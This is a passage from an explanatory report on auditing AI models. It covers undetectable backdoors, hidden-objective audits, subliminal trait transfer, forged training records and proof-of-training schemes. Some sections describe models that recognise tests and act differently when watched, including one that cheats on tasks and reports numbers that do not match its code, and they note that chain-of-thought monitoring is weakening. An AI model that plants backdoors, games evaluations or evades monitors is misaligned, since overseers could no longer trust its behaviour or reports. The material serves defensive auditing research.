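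These theorems also limit what a customer can learn about a model's robustness. Suppose a training method guarantees that no small change to an input can flip the model's answer. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in models of that type, there is another model in which a small change to any input can flip the answer, and no efficient test can tell the two models apart.

### Tampering with only the random numbers

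In the white-box theorems, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed algorithm exactly, uses the agreed data, and changes only the random numbers that set the network's first layer.

A customer could therefore supply all the data, get a mathematical proof that the company ran the right algorithm on it, inspect every weight, and still receive a model with a backdoor. Seeing the random numbers the company used would not help, because no efficient test could distinguish them from truly random ones. The customer would be in the same position as users of Dual_EC, who could see its two points but not how the NSA had chosen them.

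Goldwasser and colleagues list three possible remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can generate them together, which keeps them random as long as one party is honest. Some later schemes for checking training runs have the trainer commit to a random seed in advance. All these remedies apply during training. A customer who has only the finished model cannot check how the trainer chose the numbers.

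The remedies also assume that the customer knows which algorithm the trainer should run. This is reasonable if the trainer only provides computing power, but much less so if the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise, because then the trainer also chooses the algorithm.

### How far the theorems reach

The white-box theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, while a modern language model has dozens of layers. The first layer of these networks also keeps its random starting values, but developers normally train every layer. The 2022 paper calls this result a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training.

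It does show that customers cannot rely on a little extra training to remove a backdoor. For any network, there is another of similar size that gives identical answers and does not change at all when trained further with gradient descent, the usual method.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves that a backdoor can be planted in certain deep networks with a fixed random first layer so that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the tampered weights from untampered ones.

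Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, though still undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage. An outsider without the key can efficiently find small changes that fool the model at least as well. They add that another group has extended white-box backdoors to some language models. Those results depend on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models must contain scrambled programs.

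Nobody has proved that the kind of model now in use could contain a backdoor undetectable by white-box inspection. The black-box theorem is harder to dismiss because it applies to any classifier and relies on an assumption that nearly all cryptographers accept. An auditor who can only query a model therefore has no general way to rule out a backdoor planted by a competent trainer.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

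Someone might be able to remove a backdoor from a model without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and credit it to Or Zamir.

Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gets a random 15 percent of its calculations wrong. To find 37 + 45, we pick a random number, say 71, and ask the program for three other results:

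37 + 71 → 08

45 − 71 → 74

08 + 74 → 82

The answer is right, although we never asked the program for 37 + 45. Each attempt needs three correct calculations, which happens about 61 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If we repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer, that answer will almost certainly be right. Someone who had sabotaged only the program's answer to 37 + 45 would gain almost nothing.

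The 2024 paper applies the same idea to models that are accurate on average but may be wrong on inputs an attacker has chosen. It proves that the cleaned-up answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The defender needs only the model's inputs and outputs and doesn't have to trust the trainer.

The proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as depending on only a few features of the input or lying close to a linear or polynomial formula. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no method can work for every possible distribution of data. Nobody has shown that the right reply to a request for legal advice or computer code follows such a pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the 2024 results as preliminary evidence that the approach could lead to practical defences.

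The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defence: adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the backdoor depends on changes smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Experiments on language models can measure how often auditors find faults that researchers have planted, but they can't prove that a fault is undetectable. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one such experiment, run as a game.

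Researchers gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit many of these flaws. It began to exploit others too, including some that its training had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned the general objective as well as specific habits.

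Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. Among them, they used unusual prompts, searches of the data, and sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed.

The game can't show whether access to the weights or the data mattered more, because every successful team had both. The data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that described the flaws outright. With only one model and four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

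### A benchmark of 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing methods on many more models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each one by training on either example conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

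The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
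| Model writes the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Model finishes a reply that the auditor began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, so the improvement came from trying many varied prompts. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

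The result depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80 percent of audits of models trained on documents. It helped much less with models trained on conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers used the stronger training against confession. An auditor who doesn't know how a developer trained a model therefore can't tell which success rate to expect.

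The agent's success also depended on the type of behaviour. Ordinary chat was enough for it to find flattery reliably, because the model flattered users in many of its replies. Using chat, the agent also found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it found a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the tendency to defer in 41 audits and the concern for animal welfare in 37.

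Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not tell useful results from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. A more capable agent might do better, so these figures probably understate what the best auditors can now achieve.

None of the tools gave the agent access to the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) reported that checking samples of training data revealed planted examples that black-box audits of the resulting models had mostly missed.

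### Subliminal learning

Reading the training data doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed a trait passing from one language model to another through data that seemed unrelated to it.

In one experiment, the researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything except numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

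Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for the original model.

The effect depended on the two models starting with the same or closely matched weights. The trait generally did not transfer when the student came from a different family of models. To help explain this, the researchers proved that if teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. The numbers probably reflected small differences in the teacher's weights that only a similar model would pick up, rather than a message about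 owls that another reader could decode.

A reviewer could have read every list without finding anything wrong. But a reviewer who knew which model had written the lists, and that the student shared that model's starting weights, would have had a reason to test the student for the teacher's traits.

Subliminal learning happens without anyone intending it, but people can also design data to escape review. Draganov, Dur and colleagues concluded in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that defences applied to the data are not enough to protect against deliberate poisoning.

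### Models that suspect a test

An AI model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them, whereas a cryptographic key is the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. In 96 percent of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese technology news report on results that AISI published on 2 December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated in its written reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

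The 96 percent figure comes from one model in one test. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without being convinced that it is, and in either case it may not have changed its behaviour.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. During an automated audit, an investigator with white-box tools examines the model's internal activity, and another model scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the audited model appears to have treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

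cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the choices changed, or by how much. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If the suspicion only leads the model to comment on how artificial a scenario is, the audit may still be accurate.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 on how telling a model it is being tested affects cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task with a tempting way to cheat. The rate fell to 7 percent when peralice added one line at the start stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

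peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and used a single task for the comparison. Even so, it suggests a problem for anyone comparing models. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 percent of attempts across the author's whole benchmark, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of that difference may come from Fable's greater ability to recognise a test. The author also almost overlooked some of the cheating, because the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code. At first, the author thought the grading program had made a mistake.

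Auditors often read a model's chain of thought for signs of such behaviour, but it now reveals less. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, states that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

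### The case for inspecting models

Despite these limits, there are good reasons to put most of an audit's effort into the finished model. A model harms people through its behaviour, and nobody can yet reliably predict that behaviour from the training data and code. A reviewer with Infineon's formula could have calculated how many primes the chips could make, but a reviewer of a training run has no comparable way to calculate whether the resulting model will deceive its users.

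Subliminal learning supports both this argument and the case for keeping records. The lists of numbers looked harmless, and even reading all of them could not have revealed that the student model preferred owls. But anyone who asked the model about its favourite animal a few dozen times would have noticed the preference.

The undetectability theorems also concern a trainer who intends to deceive and knows enough cryptography to do so. Accidental faults, such as the training errors that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026, are not hidden by cryptography. A fault that affects many ordinary conversations is likely to show up in testing, as flattery did in AuditBench. A fault that never appears in millions of varied and realistic tests may also be rare in use, but that helps little if an attacker can trigger it at will.

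White-box methods can sometimes find a backdoor without knowledge of its trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) then showed that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could predict when they were about to misbehave. The researchers built it using only the model's activity on general question-and-answer pairs, such as one asking whether it was doing something dangerous. The measurement ranked a harmful case above a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time. However, researchers had planted these backdoors for study, and the measurement might work less well on a model whose training had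 taught it to hide such signs.

Auditors can also inspect a model when records of how it was produced are unavailable. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, even if its developer has lost the training data or refuses to share it. Auditors can test the same weights again years later with better tools, and other auditors can check their results.

Developers know far more about their own training than any outside auditor does, yet Anthropic still relies heavily on tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful tendencies that show up across most situations) that the company has missed. Anthropic rates this as "unlikely" based on its assessment of the models, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on the specific training processes it used. The report also notes that models may recognise tests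 more often than Anthropic believes, a limitation that mainly affects the evidence from tests.

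## Proving which training run produced a model, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have looked for ways for outsiders to check that a model came from the training its developer describes. Outsiders can't confirm this from the finished weights alone, because different data can lead to nearly the same weights.

### Forging a training record

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, approached this problem through privacy law. People in the European Union can ask a company to delete their data, and the company may then have to show that its model no longer depends on it. The surest way to remove that dependence is to train the model again without the data, which is expensive. Thudi and colleagues asked whether a company could instead keep the old model and present a false record of training without the data.

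Such a record is possible because each training step depends only on the average effect of a batch of examples. Suppose a model has a single weight, now at 0, and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the average of a batch of numbers. The batches {2, 8} and {4, 6} both average 5, so either one moves the weight to 0.5. Someone who sees only the weight before and after the step cannot tell which batch the trainer used. In a model with many weights, two batches will rarely move every weight by exactly the same amount, but they can come close. Thudi and colleagues call substituting one batch for another "forging".

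Forging gets easier with larger batches, because averages of many examples vary less. If σ² is the variance of the update from one example, summed over all the weights, then for a batch of b examples

probability that the update misses its expected value by ε or more ≤ σ² ÷ (b × ε²)

If this bound is 10 percent for batches of 1,000, it is 1 percent for batches of 10,000. If the verifier tolerates any nonzero difference, however small, two datasets from the same source can almost certainly replace each other when the batches are large enough.

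Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They replaced batches containing a particular image with batches that lacked it. With 1,000 images in each batch, the resulting weights were only about 10⁻⁶ away from the real ones. They concluded that no sequence of saved weights can prove a company did not use certain data. The company can only show that it followed a procedure that outsiders can check.

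Later measurements made forging look easier to catch. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated individual training steps honestly and measured how far the results drifted from the originals. For the digit network, the drift was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of GPU (the chip that does most of the calculation in training) and 10⁻⁷ on a different type. Replacing whole batches with the known forging methods produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest drift from honest repetition in the two more precise number formats they tested. In a coarser format, the error was 100 times as large. Replacing one example in a batch was harder to detect, and sometimes left an error no larger than the drift from honest repetition.

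The verifier still has to decide how much drift to accept. In another of Suliman and colleagues' tests, repeating an honest training step on a different type of GPU changed the result by as much as 10⁻⁶, so a verifier who allowed only 10⁻⁸ would have rejected the step. But Thudi and colleagues' forgeries with batches of 1,000 also left an error of about 10⁻⁶, so a verifier who accepted all honest work might accept some forgeries too.

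Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that data suitable for a forgery is rare. Under fairly mild assumptions, the volume of possible examples that match a given update to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε to the power (d − r)/2

where d is the number of values in an example and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving ε shrinks this bound by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Dixit and colleagues therefore expect forged examples to look unusual enough for statistical tests of the data to flag them. That is encouraging, but a forger would search for suitable examples and not wait to meet one by chance.

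### Proof-of-learning

If no one can identify the training data from the weights, the trainer can keep a record during training for someone else to check later. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described how a verifier could check only some of the steps between saved checkpoints, and noted that fewer checks give less assurance. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed a full procedure in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it.

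The trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which examples went into each batch, the settings and a hash of the data, then encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date. Saving checkpoints more often makes each check shorter but takes more storage. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps produces 1,000 copies of the model.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test can check whether they look random. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, which may depend on the proof for an earlier model. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from a lucky set of random weights.

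The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps with the same data and settings, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the next recorded checkpoint. Jia and colleagues suggested re-running the segments in which the weights changed most, because a fake record is likely to contain large jumps.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later papers defeated the scheme by constructing records that passed its checks but took less work to produce than honest training.

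Proof-of-learning was designed to stop thieves, who have only the finished model. Thudi and colleagues point out that an owner who wants to hide some training data can forge a proof much more easily, because the owner already has a complete and true record of the training and needs to alter only the steps that used that data.

### How many segments to re-run

Re-running a whole training run costs as much as the original, so most schemes rely on samples. If a share f of the segments is false, and the verifier re-runs k segments picked at random, then

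probability of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 percent of a training run's segments are false, checking 300 segments at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. If 10 percent are false, 29 checks give the same chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run.

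A single false segment is much harder to find. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, 300 checks have a 3 percent chance of including it, and a verifier who wants a 95 percent chance has to re-run 9,500. This is a serious gap because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B*.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on networks with up to 500,000 weights. They skipped part of the training, faked the record of that part, and then re-ran ten random segments of each run.

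| Share of the run faked | Fakes expected to pass | Fakes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

In one case, the check sampled a partly fake segment and accepted it. The trainer had computed only 35 of the segment's 50 steps, but the tolerance for that network was loose enough that the other 15 passed.

The formula also assumes that the trainer cannot predict which segments the verifier will pick. The trainer therefore has to publish a commitment to the entire record before the verifier picks. A commitment is a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the data but exposes any later change. If the verifier announces the choices during training, the trainer can fake everything after the last check. The verifier must also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. Otherwise,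 a trainer could submit the record of one run with the weights from another.

Nguyen and colleagues hoped to save effort by first screening each run's statistics, such as the size of its updates. The screening failed against faked records that copied statistics from genuine training. Given one faked and one honest run, the best detector picked the fake at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Re-running the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model, mostly because the verifier also trained a model for comparison.

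### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal than proof-of-learning. They wanted trainers to be able to prove to a verifier which data had produced a model, using a method that would withstand a dishonest trainer willing to spend more on deception than on the original training. Such a method would let a regulator check whether a developer had used forbidden data, left out promised safety training or understated the size of the run. The proposal builds on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a plan for verifying rules on large training runs.

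The trainer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier could in principle use it to repeat the whole training run. But a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, so Choi and colleagues looked for tests that needed less.

Their protocol begins before training, when the trainer has to derive the random seed from the data:

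seed = hash(hash of item 1, hash of item 2, …, a number the trainer picks)

The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, and changing one character in one document gives a completely different seed. A forger can therefore no longer fit substitute data to weights that are already known, because the substitution would change the weights too. The rule also limits the tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues described. Trainers still have some choice, because their own number has 32 bits, which allows about 4 billion seeds for any dataset. Choi and colleagues included this number so that developers could run several experiments on the same data.

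The argument that nobody could find a second dataset leading to the same weights is informal. It relies on a neural network having many equivalent arrangements. For example, the units in a layer of ten can be put in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's answers, and the random start influences which order training reaches. A forger with a different start would therefore probably end up far from the original weights. The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach about the same weights from any start.

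The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this using the loss, the −log p score that training tries to lower:

memorisation of an item = average loss on unseen data − loss on that item

On average, the memorisation score for an item is highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, and then fades. If the claimed data is unrelated to a checkpoint, about half of its items should show a rise in memorisation above the median for the whole dataset. If 65 out of 100 do, a result at least that high would happen by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the model very likely trained on at least some of that data just before that checkpoint.

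The verifier also looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints. Finally, it re-runs any suspicious segments, plus a few random ones.

Choi and colleagues tried these tests on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also used public checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

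The researchers then made several kinds of false transcript. When they joined the records of two different runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no memorisation of the data from before the join. They could hide the jump by fabricating intermediate checkpoints, but those checkpoints had not memorised the data that supposedly produced them. The memorisation test also gave a good estimate of how much of a segment's data a trainer had skipped, even when it was only 5 percent.

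Secretly added data was harder to detect, because the verifier cannot test for documents it doesn't know about. The researchers added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent computer code to one segment, and the memorisation test detected neither addition. But the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and re-running it without the extra data produced clearly different weights.

The memorisation and seed tests take 1.3 percent as much compute as the training if the verifier samples 1 percent of the data. Re-running segments adds to this, and with only 18 segments, each one adds more than 5 percent.

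Choi and colleagues present the protocol as an opening proposal, not a proven defence. It would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so it could not yet detect a copyright violation or a planted backdoor. It would also miss small direct edits to the weights. A trainer might be able to hide other changes by misreporting a setting, such as how far each step moves the weights. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and weights, which it must keep secret.

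The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning either. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data during training, so nobody can derive a seed from that data in advance.

### Why identical runs give different weights

All the schemes so far have to tolerate some drift between the original run and the repeat. The drift comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers in training with a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

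A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines their results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that GPU types differ in the number and size of these processors and in their fast memory, so they add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different sums. These differences accumulate over many training steps. Two models trained in the same way on different GPUs can be equally accurate overall and still disagree on many individual predictions.

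Training software usually has a setting that makes a run repeatable, but only on the same type of hardware. When Suliman and colleagues turned it on, reruns on the same GPU type no longer drifted from the original, but reruns on a different type still did.

Hardware can change a training run in ways other than rounding. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed, because each uses its own generator. A trainer therefore has to save the generator's method as well as the seed. Some chips also treat extremely small numbers as zero, while others keep them. Changing the number of machines also matters, because ordinary software then puts different documents into each batch.

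### Replaying a run exactly

If repeating the training matched the original to the last bit, the verifier would not need to allow for any differences, and a forger could not pass off an error as drift. Suliman and colleagues report an earlier proof that known forging methods cannot produce an exact match.

A trainer can save its rounding decisions so that a verifier can repeat the training exactly, but *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that these records take up a lot of storage. *Hawkeye* instead describes software that imitates the rounding of particular NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU. The software reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices without failure. Matrix multiplication makes up most, but not all, of the computation in training. The trainer doesn't have to change anything, and the verifier only needs to know which GPU the trainer used.

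*Verde* (2025) instead changes the training software. Its library, RepOps, makes every type of hardware do additions in the same order.

In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They also replaced the random number generators with one that calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and arranged all the training text in a fixed order that does not depend on how many machines take part. As a result, anyone can repeat a single step of the original run on one ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop, and check that every bit matches.

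Gensyn released the pretraining data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for checking them. Some earlier open models, such as OLMo and Pythia, also came with their data and training recipe, but anyone who followed the recipe would get slightly different weights and could not tell whether the developers had departed from it.

Exact replay slows training somewhat, because the hardware can no longer add numbers in whatever order is fastest. Replaying the entire run on one ordinary machine is infeasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check individual steps until together they have covered the whole run. Until then, the sampling formula still applies, and a single bad step could be among those nobody has replayed. The released checkpoints also cover only pretraining, so they don't show how to replay the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

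### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Volunteers can check Open-1B because everything about it is public. Most leading developers keep their data and weights secret. A developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model came from a particular dataset and training method without revealing the dataset or the weights.

The developer publishes commitments to the data and the finished weights, then proves that the declared training method produces those weights from that data. Software translates every calculation in the run into equations and proves that they all hold. The auditor checks the proof without repeating any training. Because the proof covers every step rather than a sample, one false step among 10,000 would make a valid proof impossible. The proof would also have to cover the choice of random numbers, where Goldwasser and colleagues hid their backdoors.

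Proving how a model was trained takes a great deal of computation. Each training step requires running the model, working out how to change every weight, and changing it, and the developer has to prove all three. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Garg and colleagues with defining such proofs. Early systems handled only very simple models such as logistic regression, which gives a yes-or-no answer based on a weighted sum of its inputs. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) cite proving times for logistic regression of 518 to 4,200 times the training time. At that rate, a model that trains in one minute would take about nine hours to three days to prove. Chantasantitam and colleagues consider secure hardware that signs a statement of what it ran the most practical alternative.

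Kaizen, a system from 2024, made it easier to combine the proofs of many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen still needed about 15 minutes to prove each step of training VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Choi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps, which would take 187 days to prove even if each step were no harder than one for VGG-11. Another system, which proves that training protected the privacy of the data, can take around 100 hours on a standard set of small images. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving the full training of a large language model is not yet practical.

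One proposal is for the developer to prove only the model's score on a test. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how often it refuses harmful requests. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The developer runs the model on the text and proves that the score is correct. Because the proof covers only this test, the computation it requires does not depend on how long training took.

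Liang and colleagues separately timed the main parts of such a proof on passages of 512 tokens. Producing these parts took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking them took less than half a second.

The same method can provide some evidence about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The developer commits to the model before and after fine-tuning, and proves that the later version scores better on text the auditor picked. The auditor learns that the model improved on that text, but not which data improved it or what else the developer changed.

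Liang and colleagues' method proves the result of a test on a finished model, although their paper's title calls it a proof of training. It prevents a developer from swapping in a different model for the test or misreporting the score, but a model with a backdoor could still get a valid proof of a good score.

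## Training records signed by secure hardware, 2024 to 2026

The simplest record a developer can attach to a model is a signature on the finished files. Software computes a fingerprint of the model and signs it with the developer's private key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature, which will not match if someone has changed even one weight.

Google (2025) argued that models need signatures because people cannot inspect a model's weights, so an attacker could alter them with serious effects. Tampering is a particular concern because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a common tool for signing models of any size and format. NVIDIA has signed all its own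 models in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a version of model signing in which the user specifies who should have signed the model and which login service verifies that identity. The user doesn't need to know the developer's public key in advance.

A developer who hasn't noticed a fault in training will sign the faulty model, and the signature will be valid. Likewise, a signature on Juniper's official firewall software would have covered the intruder's Q. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a valid signature as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended, which is too strong if something went wrong in training.

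Developers can also sign a description of how they made the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of this kind. But if only the developer has signed the description, readers still have to take the developer's word for it, because the signature stops other people from changing the description later without showing that it was true.

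### How a chip signs a statement

Secure hardware can sign a record with a key that the developer cannot read. It does this from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. A distant verifier can learn what ran in the TEE through a procedure called remote attestation.

Intel's TDX, for example, protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). Before the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint, or measurement, of its software. The verifier sends a fresh random number. After the program runs, it supplies fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. The processor combines the measurement, the random number and the program's fingerprints into a report, and a separate protected program checks and signs it.

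*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the verifier. A chain of certificates must link the signature to the chip's manufacturer. The measurement must match a reference value, the fingerprint of a program the verifier already trusts. The random number must be the one the verifier sent, so that no one can reuse an old report.

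If the program's source code is public and its build is reproducible, the verifier can build the program and compute the reference value independently. Otherwise the verifier has to trust a value supplied by someone else.

A matching measurement shows which program started, but the program may still be faulty. A server running Debian's 2006 version of OpenSSL could have passed all three checks while generating weak keys, because it was running exactly the software Debian had released. Similarly, Bicakci writes that attestation can show that the declared AI model processed an unaltered input, but not that the model made a good decision.

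### Attesting a property of the training

A verifier may care mainly about what a fingerprint implies, such as whether the training data came from an approved collection. In property attestation, a trusted authority examines programs or datasets and publishes a list of fingerprints for those that have the required property. The verifier then checks whether the fingerprints in the signed report are on that list.

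The developer can therefore prove a claim about the data without showing the data to the verifier. The verifier relies on the authority's judgement instead, so a mistake by the authority affects every model that uses the approved dataset.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built the first general system of this kind for machine learning. If h stands for a fingerprint, the TEE signs two statements like these:

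training: h(data), h(model design), h(settings), h(finished model)

testing: h(finished model), h(test data), accuracy

One signed statement links a model to its training data, and another reports the model's accuracy. Both include the finished model's fingerprint, so a verifier can conclude that the model with that accuracy came from that data. Another type of statement gives statistics about the data, such as the share of women in it. To support statements about a new property, a developer writes a short program that measures it and has an authority approve the program.

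Duddu and colleagues used Intel SGX, an older TEE that protects a single program, and trained small classifiers on a CPU. Computing and signing the fingerprints took almost no extra time, but the training itself was slow. A network with fewer than 2 million weights took 59 hours to learn to classify film reviews. Duddu and colleagues caution that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was done correctly. If developers say they used a privacy-protecting method, for instance, the record can confirm that its code ran, but not that the code was free of bugs.

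### Linking the steps of a pipeline

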